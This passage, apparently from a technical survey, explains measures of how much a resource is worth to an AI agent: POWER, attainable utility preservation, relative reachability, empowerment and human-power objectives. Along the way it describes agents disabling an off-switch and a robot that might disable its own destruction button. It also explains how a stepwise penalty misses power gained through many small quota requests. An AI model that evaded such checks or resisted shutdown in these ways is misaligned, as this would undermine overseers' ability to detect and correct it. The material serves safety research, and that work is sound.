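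In the GPU example, the larger machine brought 3 units of reward per step in the long training run, and its access value was 15.3. Now suppose the machine and the agent's goal stay the same, but other agents may already be using the machine, which divides its speed equally among the jobs. With one other job on it, the agent gets 1.5 per step. Requesting the machine is then worth 13.15, compared with 10 for staying on the small one, so the access value drops to 3.15. With two other jobs, the agent gets 1 per step, the same as on its own machine, and the access value is 0.

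The results for agents with identical goals suggest that a resource can be worth more to an agent when a more capable partner holds it. An agent that leaves a spare GPU to a more capable colleague working on the same job may therefore be acting sensibly, even though a calculation based only on the agent's own position would count this as a missed advantage.

In the corridor, part of the AI's gain comes from being able to restrict someone else. If two agents need the only key to a set of rooms, the one that takes it gets access to the rooms and decides whether the other can enter. If its goal rewards doing better than the other agent, that control could make the key worth taking even if the rooms were useless.

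An experimenter can borrow Harris's method of holding one side's behavior fixed. The experimenter writes a fixed script for the other users of the sandbox, treats it as part of the environment, and computes the best the tested agent can do against it. This single-agent problem has a definite answer, but the answer holds only for that script. Other users who noticed the agent hoarding machines might start hoarding too, and the calculation would not account for this unless the script included it.

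### The limits of the experiments

Harris concedes that the model suits an extreme case, in which the AI learns so much faster than the human that the human has no time to respond. It fits poorly when the agents are roughly equal, as in a game of chess between two good players, and it may misrepresent a period when AI systems are only somewhat ahead. The AI has perfect information about the human's policy, while the human learns without considering that a capable AI might exist. The model therefore can't show whether two agents with the same goal would still guard against each other because neither fully understood the other.

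The policy that the AI follows while the human is learning also matters. In all the published two-agent results, the AI moves at random during this stage. In early tests of other starting policies, the human often did worse against the optimised AI when the starting policy was a fixed routine, although the posts give no figures.

Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, a handful out of hundreds of experiments. They would especially like to see other goal distributions tested, since real-world rewards are sparser than uniform ones and often follow power laws, with a few outcomes worth far more than all the others. Such distributions would also matter for pricing. If one cell in a maze is worth a thousand times as much as the rest, the key that opens it is very valuable and every other key is nearly worthless, so an average over keys would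 describe none of them well.

### POWERplay and the size of the problem

Ten days after the third post, Harris released the code as POWERplay, an open-source Python toolkit that Gladstone AI had written for its own research. It estimates POWER for one agent, or for a human and an AI in the arrangement described above. Users can define their own environments and policies, run the calculation on their own machines, and draw the results as maps or animations. One set of functions reproduces the figures in the posts. The download is about 500 megabytes and includes finished results for comparison. Harris hoped that a graduate student who knew some Python could repeat the published experiments within an hour and have new results within a week.

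A second agent multiplies the number of states, as an added resource does, but by more, because every position of one agent combines with every position of the other. Two agents on the 220-cell grid have 48,400 joint states, and three in the 31-cell maze have 29,791. For two agents on the 220-cell grid at γ = 0.99, the AI's part of the calculation alone takes about 2 trillion steps for 10,000 pairs of goals at 917 sweeps each. One computer can still do this with efficient code, and using fewer sweeps or pairs of goals would reduce the number of steps. With a third agent on that grid, there would be more than 10 million joint states, and the same calculation would take nearly 500 trillion steps.

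## Attainable utility: measuring an action by what it changes for other goals

POWER averages over goals, but a tester can also measure how much an action changes what the agent could achieve under each goal separately. Researchers originally developed this comparison to stop agents from causing damage that their designers had not thought to forbid.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot with a badly specified reward function. If the robot merely goes to the wrong place, its designers can correct the reward and try again, but the correction comes too late if it breaks expensive equipment on the way. Nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone, but broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve. A robot that keeps its ability to pursue a wide range of goals will therefore probably keep its ability to pursue the right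 one.

An agent's attainable utility for a goal is the optimal value it could reach for that goal, whether or not it is pursuing the goal. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures an action by how much it changes the agent's attainable utility for other goals.

### The penalty and its scale

The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which need not include the right one. For auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i perfectly. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The penalty adds up the absolute differences over the auxiliary goals:

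PENALTY(s, a) = the sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent then learns from a modified reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the actual task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. SCALE(s), the sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅), is the agent's total attainable utility if it does nothing for a step.

In the GPU example at γ = 0.9, the three jobs can serve as auxiliary goals. Doing nothing means staying on the small machine for one step, after which the agent can still request the larger one.

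| Auxiliary goal | Request now | Do nothing for one step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long training run | 25.3 | 23.77 | +1.53 |
| Short script | 9.1 | 10 | −0.9 |
| Job too big for the small machine | 8.1 | 7.29 | +0.81 |

The absolute changes add up to 3.24 and the middle column to 41.06, so the request's scaled penalty is 3.24 / 41.06, or about 0.079, which is then multiplied by λ.

The penalty is scaled because units of reward are arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 10 leaves each goal's best policy unchanged but makes the penalty ten times as large. Dividing by SCALE cancels that factor, but it doesn't cancel a constant added to every reward. Adding 1 to each reward in the example raises every value by 10 and lowers the scaled penalty to 0.046, although no goal has changed in substance. Turner and colleagues also let designers divide by the penalty of some mild action,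 which removes this problem too.

Scaling also gives λ the same meaning in different environments. When an episode ends, the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so all their values drop to zero and the penalty before scaling equals SCALE. Ending the episode therefore always reduces the agent's reward by exactly λ. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, an agent with λ above 1 will never reach the goal.

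### Gains, losses and the sign

AUP takes absolute values, so it treats a gain in ability the same as a loss. To tell whether an action left the agent better placed, one has to keep the sign of the change.

Suppose an agent reserves a block of GPUs, and a tester measures how this changes the attainable utility of five auxiliary goals. Two of the goals are training runs, which gain 4 each. Two others need the budget that the reservation used up, and they lose 3 each. The fifth doesn't change. The mean signed change is (4 + 4 − 3 − 3 + 0)/5 = 0.4, and the mean absolute change is 14/5 = 2.8. An action that raised the attainable utility of all five goals by 0.4 would have the same mean signed change, but its mean absolute change would be only 0.4.

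The signed mean is directly related to the earlier measures. When rewards depend only on states, the current state's reward is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels in the subtraction. The signed mean is then γ times the difference in average optimal value between the state the action leads to and the state inaction leads to. In the GPU example, *waiting* has an average optimal value of 15 and *small* has 14.47, and 0.9 times the difference is about 0.48, which matches the mean of the changes in the table. If the average reward is also the same in every state, an action with a positive signed mean seeks more POWER than doing nothing does.

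Turner proves in his dissertation that the mean absolute change is never smaller than the size of the signed mean. An action that raises or lowers average optimal value by a large amount therefore has a large AUP penalty. The converse fails, as the reservation shows, because a large penalty can go with almost no net gain. Reporting both figures helps in judging accumulation, because the signed mean gives the average gain and comparing it with the absolute mean shows whether some goals lost value.

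### Five small gridworlds, 2019

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five tiny levels, each with one possible side effect:

- In **Options**, the shortest path pushes a crate into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it.
- In **Damage**, a person paces across the agent's path, and the agent may bump into them.
- **Correction** has an off-switch that ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps.
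- In **Offset**, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and it may then put the vase back to be destroyed.
- In **Interference**, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent may block it.

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. Completing the task earned a reward of 1. The experimenters deducted 2 from the score for the side effect, but the agent did not observe this deduction. They drew 30 auxiliary goals at random, each of which gave every state a reward between 0 and 1, and set γ to 0.996 and λ to 0.67. A simple learner trained for 6,000 episodes, the first 4,000 with random moves. Most of the other agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level.

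The comparison agents differed in whether they counted gains and in their baseline, the situation they compared an action's result with. One used relative reachability, an earlier penalty that counts only the states an agent has made harder to reach.

| Agent | Baseline | Changes counted | Levels failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Doing nothing from this step on, with look-ahead | Gains and losses | None |
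| AUP without a model | Doing nothing for this step only | Gains and losses | Correction |
| Starting-state AUP | The state at the start | Gains and losses | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction AUP | Never having acted | Gains and losses | Offset |
| Decrease AUP | Doing nothing from this step on, with look-ahead | Losses | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Never having acted | Losses | Correction, Offset |
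| Ordinary learner | None | None | Options, Damage, Correction |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop the pallet, because the pallet's own movement counts as a change. The inaction baseline, the situation that would hold had the agent done nothing, avoids this problem but fails in Offset. The vase would have been destroyed without the agent, so after rescuing it the agent is penalized at every step for as long as the vase stays intact. To avoid the penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with inaction at that same step, which Turner and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline, removes the incentive to put it back.

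Correction is the most relevant test for accumulation, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve nearly any goal. A penalty on losses alone misses this gain. The model-free agent was also penalized for gains and still failed, because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. By the paper's calculation, this comparison gives a penalty of only 1 for a goal that rewards staying on, whereas a comparison with shutdown would give 1/(1−γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. Full AUP avoids the problem by simulating several steps of inaction after the action and comparing the resulting positions.

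These results come from levels with one hazard each, and Turner and colleagues' baseline seems designed to handle two of them, so the results are good evidence about incentives but weak evidence about reliability elsewhere. More surprisingly, just five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate in Options. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that optimal values for different goals tend to rise and fall together.

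Measuring the penalty accurately takes many more goals than training an agent with it. According to a bound in Turner's dissertation, 738 sampled goals are enough to estimate the mean absolute change to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, if rewards and normalised values lie between 0 and 1. Thirty goals guarantee only that the estimate is within 0.25 at the same confidence. These are worst cases and actual errors are usually smaller, but an experimenter measuring the value of a resource should still use more goals than the small samples that worked for training.

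### SafeLife, 2020

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved from levels with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent walks through a large grid and earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns stand in the way, and disturbing them does not affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from those that would have been there without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

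Random rewards for individual screens would not work here, because no agent could learn so many unrelated values. Instead, the experimenters let an agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each screen into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Nobody designed this reward with green cells in mind, but the paper's description of it as "randomly generated" slightly overstates its randomness, because training on the game had shaped it. The agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue this reward and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty. The formula dropped SCALE and divided by the number of auxiliary goals.

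The experiments covered four tasks. For each task, the agents trained on sets of eight randomly generated levels, with several runs per set, and were scored on those same levels. The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO's | AUP's reward relative to PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
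| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A cruder agent, penalized for every difference between the current screen and the first one, disturbed fewer green cells than AUP in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. In the third task, where the screen changes by itself, it usually earned no reward.

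One auxiliary goal also worked better than four or eight, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Raising λ far enough made the agent stop moving. The study shows that a single goal can protect many things nobody mentioned, and it gives early evidence that learned estimates can replace exact values. The test was whether green cells survived, so it doesn't show that one goal is enough to measure what an action is worth.

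Both studies are dated in that they trained small agents from scratch on games. In 2022, Turner's dissertation recast the problem as a game between a human and an AI, in which the human reveals the objective only after the AI has begun to act. A good plan balances average reward before the human reveals the objective against POWER at that moment. The dissertation leaves open how many auxiliary goals AUP needs and whether the method can guarantee low regret in this game. In a note, Turner doubts that the answers matter much for the success of AI alignment and encourages readers who want to reduce the risk of extinction to look elsewhere. His doubt concerns AUP as a safety method and doesn't affect the arithmetic of attainable utility.

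### Reachable states and future tasks

Relative reachability replaces the auxiliary goals with one goal per state, which is to reach it. A state n steps away has reachability γ^n, and a state the agent can't reach has reachability 0. The method compares each state's reachability with its baseline value and penalizes only decreases. At γ = 0.9, moving a state from three steps away to five adds a penalty of 0.729 − 0.590 = 0.139, and making it unreachable instead adds a penalty of 0.729.

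Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive almost the same rule from a different starting point. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards. So they reward the agent for its ability to complete an unknown future task, which is to reach a randomly chosen state. The reward is proportional to the average of γ^n over all states, which is an average optimal value for a particular goal distribution.

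On its own, this reward can give the agent an incentive to interfere with events around it. In a sushi restaurant example, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. The agent takes the dish off the belt because an eaten dish is of no use for future tasks. A two-state example shows how common this problem is. Suppose the environment would by default move permanently from one state to another, and the agent can prevent this. At γ = 0.9, the agent has an incentive to prevent the move unless the second state is at least ten times as likely as the first to be the future goal.

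The remedy is a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, that represents what would happen by default. The calculation also runs an imaginary agent that has followed the baseline policy since the beginning. The real agent gets a reward for a future task only to the extent that the imaginary one could also complete it. In an environment without chance events, each state contributes the lower of the two agents' reachabilities. If a state is three steps from the real agent and five from the imaginary one, it contributes 0.590 rather than 0.729. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the agent then can't increase this reward by departing from the baseline policy, and that the incentives match those of relative reachability.

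The baseline policy is meant to describe a default, which need not be a good outcome. If doing nothing leads to something bad, the agent has not caused it, so it isn't the agent's side effect.

In the gridworld experiments, an agent whose only extra reward was for being able to return to its starting state avoided breaking a vase. It failed when the task required an irreversible action, because it had then lost that reward and had no incentive to avoid further side effects. The future-task agent with exact values and a baseline policy avoided side effects and interference in every environment where the computation was feasible. Without the baseline policy, it interfered with the sushi in every episode. In a level with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. A learned approximation caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent with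 no extra reward.

Relative reachability and the future-task reward with a baseline policy cannot measure accumulation, because they leave out anything the agent gains over the default. Those gains are what the value assigned to a resource should reflect. AUP counts them, so it is the natural candidate of the three.

### AUP as a yardstick for accumulation

How much of a gain AUP registers depends on the baseline. For the long training run in the GPU example, three reasonable comparisons give three different figures:

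| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting now, against doing nothing for one step | 25.3 − 23.77 | 1.53 |
| Having the larger machine, against never having acted | 30 − 25.3 | 4.7 |
| Being allowed to request it, against being barred | 25.3 − 10 | 15.3 |

The last two are the holding value and the access value. The stepwise figure is smaller than either because an agent that does nothing now can send the request on the next step. The comparison measures only the loss from one step of delay, which in this example is 1−γ times the access value, or a hundredth of it at γ = 0.99. Full AUP looks several steps ahead, which raises the figure only to 4.7, because an agent that has waited can still send the request.

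The penalty is a correspondingly weak deterrent here. With the scaled penalty of 0.079, an agent whose task is the long training run would request the machine unless λ were above about 190. Even if the whole task were worth 1, as in the gridworlds, λ would have to exceed 7.7, more than ten times the value used there.

The limit on how far POWER can differ between two states one step apart also applies to the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the dissertation puts the mean absolute change between two such states below 1 before scaling, compared with almost 10 without the limit at γ = 0.9. The limit is sensible for a robot pacing the factory floor. But it also applies to an agent that can log in to an elevated account in one step and log out in the next, however much the account helps with its job, so a tester who relied on the penalty would conclude that the login hardly mattered.

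A stepwise comparison can also miss a series of small gains. Suppose each auxiliary goal's attainable utility is proportional to the agent's current quota, and the agent raises its quota by 1% with each request. A tester who flags any action that changes attainable utility by more than 5% will never flag these requests, although the quota doubles after 70 of them. Each comparison starts from the quota that the previous requests secured.

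The scaling makes this worse. A single request that multiplied the quota by ten would have a scaled penalty of 9. In steps of 1%, the same increase takes 232 requests, and their penalties add up to only 2.32, because SCALE grows along with the quota. An agent trained with this penalty would have an incentive to raise the quota in small steps.

Delayed gains cause a similar problem. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the harmful version with an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise comparison that looks ahead penalises the agent for opening the door, whatever it does next. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, and the agent has no further reason to prevent it. The same happens when an agent requests a quota increase that will go through unless the agent cancels it. The comparison counts the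 increase at most once, when the agent files the request, and treats leaving the request in place as doing nothing.

The inaction baseline is therefore better than the stepwise one for measurement. It compares the agent's quota with what the quota would have been if the agent had made no requests, so it shows a doubling even if the quota grew gradually. The agent in Offset puts the vase back only when the penalty is part of its reward, so that objection doesn't apply if a tester computes the figure after the run and never trains on it.

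The tester has to decide what doing nothing means. In a sandbox, it could mean that the agent sends no commands while the clock, the job queue and the other users carry on. If chance is involved, Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's outcome with the outcome of doing nothing under the same random events, not with an average over all possible random events. They doubt that anyone could do this outside a simulation, but in a sandbox an experimenter may be able to restart the environment with the same random seed.

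A penalty aimed only at accumulation could count gains and ignore losses. Averaged over the five goals above, the gains are 1.6 and the losses 1.2, and the difference is the signed mean of 0.4. This penalty would still discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, but it would let the agent push the crate into the corner. It would also treat repairing a faulty job queue like taking over a colleague's quota, since both raise the agent's own attainable utility. AUP can't distinguish the two either, because every value in its formula is the agent's own. A tester can tell them apart by also computing attainable utility for the other users, because the repair raises theirs and the takeover lowers the colleague's.

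## Empowerment and counts of reachable goals

POWER and attainable utility both need a set of goals, and a different set can change the result. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is defined without goals. It is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about its later state. An agent has high empowerment if its choice of actions strongly affects which state it ends up in, whether or not any of those states are worth reaching.

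### Influence measured in bits

Suppose an observer has to guess which state an agent will be in n steps from now. Learning which actions the agent will take usually improves the guess, and mutual information measures by how much. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. The amount depends on how the agent chooses, since an observer learns nothing from the actions of an agent that always does the same thing. Empowerment uses whichever way of choosing gives the largest amount:

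empowerment(s, n) = the maximum, over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions, of the mutual information between the actions and the state n steps later

Information theorists call such a maximum the capacity of a channel. Here the environment is the channel, the actions are the input, and the later state is the output.

When nothing happens by chance, the actions settle the later state completely. The information they carry is then equal to the observer's uncertainty beforehand, which is greatest when every reachable state is equally likely. In a deterministic world, empowerment is therefore log2 of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps. On a 3×3 grid where the agent can stay or step to a neighbouring cell, this gives:

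| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | log2 5 = 2.32 | log2 9 = 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Middle of a side | log2 4 = 2.00 | log2 7 = 2.81 | 3.17 |
| Corner | log2 3 = 1.58 | log2 6 = 2.58 | 3.17 |

In four steps the agent can reach any cell from any other, so empowerment no longer differs between positions. POWER still differs at γ = 0.9, because a longer walk delays the reward.

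Empowerment and POWER also scale differently with the number of reachable states. Each doubling adds one bit of empowerment, so going from 10 states to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10. With independent uniform rewards, POWER increases far less from 10 states to 100 than from 1 to 10.

Randomness in the outcomes of actions lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent can keep its small machine or request a larger one. If the queue always granted the request, the agent would have 1 bit of empowerment. If the queue grants half of all requests, the agent has 0.32 bits, and it reaches that value only by sending a request 40% of the time. No agent with a goal would choose its actions this way, because 40% is just the frequency at which the outcome reveals most about the action.

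In the earlier key example, an agent that may not take the key can end up in two rooms, which is 1 bit, and an agent that may take it can end up in four, which is 2 bits. Access to the key therefore adds 1 bit over two steps or more. Holding it from the start adds nothing further, because the count doesn't include the step spent fetching it. These figures count only rooms. If the model also records whether the agent has the key, the extra states raise the 2 bits to 2.58.

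### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues compare the two measures in an appendix. One of their objections to empowerment is that someone has to choose the horizon n, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose an agent in a hub can enter any of four rooms, and must return to the hub on the next step. Its empowerment in the hub is 2 bits when n is odd, because it can end in any of the four rooms, and 0 when n is even, because it always ends in the hub. Empowerment therefore keeps alternating as n grows, whereas the hub's POWER, with independent uniform rewards, is (4/5 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 0.65 as γ approaches 1.

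Their other case concerns choices along the way. In a small version, an agent moves to one of two intermediate states, A or B, and then to one of two final states, C or D, where it stays. In the *linked* environment, A leads only to C and B only to D. In the *free* environment, A and B each lead to both. In both environments, the agent can reach either of two states after one step and either of two at any later time, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But a goal that rewards A and D is fully achievable only in the free environment.

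| Measure | Linked | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment at any horizon | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| POWER at γ = 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| POWER at γ = 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.667 |
| Capacity from actions to the whole sequence of states | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Empowerment misses the difference because it concerns the state at a single moment, whereas POWER also counts rewards along the way. Turner and colleagues suggest that a measure of information about the whole sequence of states might solve this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses such a measure, in which each action may also depend on what has happened so far. In a deterministic world, it equals log2 of the number of distinguishable sequences. It separates the linked environment from the free one, but it has no natural upper limit, and in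 the hub example it grows by 2 bits every two steps.

### Estimating empowerment from an agent's text

Computing a capacity requires the probabilities of moving from state to state, and nobody has these for a web browser or a customer-service system. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) instead estimates a related quantity, effective empowerment, from logs of what agents read and did. It is the information that an agent's present action carries about a later state when the agent acts in its usual way, averaged over the states it meets. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with γ setting how far, rather than at a fixed horizon. Unlike a capacity, effective empowerment is not maximized over ways of acting.

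Their method, EELMA, works as follows:

1. It takes triples from the logs: what the agent observed, what it did next, and something it observed later in the same run.
2. A pretrained text encoder, which the researchers train further, turns each piece of text into a list of numbers.
3. A network learns to pick out the true later observation from a batch in which the others come from different runs. It learns to do this with the action and without it.
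4. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. If knowing the action makes the true continuation easier to pick out, the action had an influence.

The encoder matters because the same state can be worded in many ways. A program that counts strings treats "agent is located at x=2,y=1" and a paraphrase of it as different states. When Song and colleagues reworded the observations in two small games, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in a gridworld and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13 bits. EELMA's estimates for individual states in these games had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with values computed directly.

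Song and colleagues proposed effective empowerment as a stand-in for general capability, so they compared it with agents' average discounted reward. WebArena is a set of simulated websites, and τ-bench tests agents that use customer-service tools.

| Environment | Agents | Relation to discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit, Shopping Admin | Four models | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
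| WebArena: Shopping | The same four | Flat |
| WebArena: all four domains pooled | 16 pairs of model and domain | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | Three sizes of Qwen2.5 | The same ranking |
| τ-bench: retail | The same three | Reversed |

The pooled 0.39 is still better than the −0.04 to 0.16 for simple measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was. But the good results come from few models, and the three OpenAI models among them solved only 5% to 17% of the tasks in each WebArena domain. In the Reddit domain, o3 solved 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o-mini solved 5 of 106, yet o3's estimated empowerment was slightly lower, at 0.39 bits against 0.42.

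The failures have identifiable causes. Song and colleagues suspect that the Shopping tasks were hard because they required reasoning about prices, not because the site was hard to navigate. In Reddit, 40% of a Qwen model's runs went to real external websites, where it reached many varied states but completed no tasks. In the retail tests, where all three models passed 3% to 7% of the tasks, the smaller models made up invalid tool calls. Each call produced a different error message, so the actions carried a lot of information about what came next.

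### The environment's opportunities or the agent's skill

Effective empowerment depends on both the environment and the agent. It is higher with boxes the agent can push than with boxes that hem the agent in. In one gridworld, removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the same grid. For the small games, Song and colleagues also computed the theoretical maximum, which depends only on the environment. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below that maximum. Someone who has only the estimate from a log can't separate the agent's influence from the environment's.

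Effective empowerment depends on the mix of tasks in the logs, even though the formula contains no goals. Suppose going left at a fork is best for an agent's task. A competent agent always goes left, so an observer learns nothing new from its action, and its effective empowerment at the fork is 0 even though the capacity there is 1 bit. An agent that chooses at random scores the full bit. Competent agents get a high score only if the logs cover tasks that call for different choices. Song and colleagues did vary the goals, and for WebArena they added goals written by a language model to get enough runs. The theorem they cite to connect empowerment with reward also assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states.

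One EELMA experiment comes close to measuring the acquisition of a resource. In a modified version of the Shopping Admin site, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information is never negative, so the estimates for the invalid attempts were off by at least 0.09 bits on average. The gap is still large enough to make EELMA a plausible way to find the moments in a log when an agent gains access to something. It doesn't show how useful the access was, since logging in to a panel that doesn't help with the task could produce the same increase.

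### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, keep the logarithm but bring the goals back. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. For each goal g, they estimate the probability P(g) that the person would attain it if they pursued it, given their limited rationality and the behaviour of everyone else. The person's power is then

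log2 of the sum, over all goals g, of P(g)^ζ, with ζ above 1

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log2 k bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log2 2 = 1 bit, while a person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log2(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit.

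Heitzig and Potham propose this measure of human power as an objective for a machine. Their robot has no reward of its own and acts to raise the power of the humans around it, without guessing what they want. The combined objective protects people who have little power. No gain for one person can make up for taking away another's last choice between two options, a loss of 1 bit. In a gridworld test, a locked door separated a human from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

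The objective does not directly limit what the robot itself accumulates. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might inadvertently gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand, and that it might disable a button that would destroy it.

A tester could also apply the formula to an AI agent by replacing the goals with tasks and P(g) with success rates. Suppose an agent's success rates on four tasks are 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and extra quota raises the last two to 0.8 and 0.5. With ζ = 2, the sum rises from 1.66 to 2.51, so the quota adds about 0.6 bits. This result describes the prospects of this particular agent rather than the best that any agent could do.

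### The 2026 revisions and the link to empowerment

The formula in the 2025 paper was partly a choice of convenience. Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive it from a list of conditions in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. A preference for reliability requires ζ to be greater than 1. P(g) is raised to the exponent ζ because an equal delay to all goals must never change which of two situations gives a person more power. The logarithm follows if a person's total power across two unconnected situations is the sum of their power in each. P(g) becomes a discounted probability, so a goal that a person is certain to reach in n steps has P(g) = γ^n, as in relative reachability.

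Heitzig and Potham also prove that their measure is at least as large as empowerment in a one-step choice if every outcome is a goal, ζ is 1 and the person is fully rational. In the queue that grants half of all requests, a person can get the small machine for certain or try for the larger one with an even chance of getting it, so their measure is log2 1.5 = 0.58 bits, while empowerment is 0.32 bits.

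The inequality can fail for people who make mistakes, and maximising the two measures then leads to different actions. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the chance of picking the intended option falls as the number of options grows, and the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options. Leaving discounting aside, the sum inside the logarithm is 5.3 for 19 options and 0.39 for 1,000. Unlike a perfect agent, a person who makes mistakes can therefore be worse off with more tools.

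Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect both measures through goal revelation, the number of bits an observer of the trajectory would learn about which goal the person was pursuing. If no two goals can be attained at once and all are equally likely, high power in Heitzig and Potham's sense guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation, and goal revelation never exceeds empowerment. According to the paper, an AI model, Claude, carried out the derivations, but the worked cases are small enough to check by hand.

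The converse guarantees don't hold. Suppose someone rewires an interface so that pursuing either of two goals produces the other's outcome. An observer can still tell which goal the person is pursuing, but the person never attains it. Even without such a swap, the measures often rank different states highest. Among 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in only 57.8%.

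### A resource that opens many worthless outcomes

The paper's other counterexample matters most for valuing resources. In it, empowerment is far higher in a setting where a person can reach none of their possible goals than in one where they can reach any of them. The person has four possible goals and three steps, and a robot decides which controls work. In the first setting, on each step the person can either flip one of seven switches, which affect none of the goals, or do nothing. This allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the second setting, the switches are dead, but the person can move to any of the four goals on any of the three steps, or never. This allows 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.

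The same thing can happen with a resource in a sandbox. Suppose an agent can leave a job done or not done. An elevated account would also let it set seven switches on a status page, giving 128 possible banners that nobody reads. The outcome is permanent, γ is close to 1, and POWER is computed with independent uniform rewards. The table shows each measure with and without the account.

| Measure | Every combination counts as a separate outcome or goal | Only the job counts |
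|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 → 8 bits | 1 → 1 bit |
| POWER | 0.667 → 0.996 | 0.667 → 0.667 |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure | 1 → 8 bits | 1 → 1 bit |

Attainable utility follows the same pattern as POWER. For an agent whose task is the job, the access value of the account is 0. All of these measures give the same result once the experimenter decides that banners don't matter. With POWER and Heitzig and Potham's measure, the experimenter can do this by choosing goals that ignore the banner. Empowerment has no goals to adjust, so the experimenter has to merge the states that differ only in their banner.

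EELMA's result would depend on the agent. An agent that ignored the switches would probably score about the same with or without the account, while one that flipped them at random would score higher, like the small models with their invalid tool calls. Merging states is also harder with EELMA, because the trained encoder determines which observations count as different. The simplest remedy would be to delete the banner from the logs before training the estimator.

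## Estimating the worth of a resource where exact planning is impossible

Value iteration goes through every state, and each resource that an agent may or may not hold doubles the number of states. A 10×10 grid with 5 such resources has 100 × 2^5 = 3,200 states, and with 20 it has about 105 million. One computer can still solve the 20-resource grid for a single goal, which takes about 480 billion steps at γ = 0.99 with five actions per state. Averaging over 10,000 goals takes nearly 5 quadrillion steps. With 40 resources, the table of values alone would fill about 880 terabytes.

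Nobody can list every state of a sandbox with files, prices and free text. Even a small simulated business has too many states to list. If a shop rents out 27 items, and each is either ready, out with a customer or being cleaned, there are about 7.6 trillion combinations before counting cash, bookings or the weather. The agent also often can't see the whole state. It may not know that a supplier is about to fail, so a planner has to weigh possible situations as well as possible actions.

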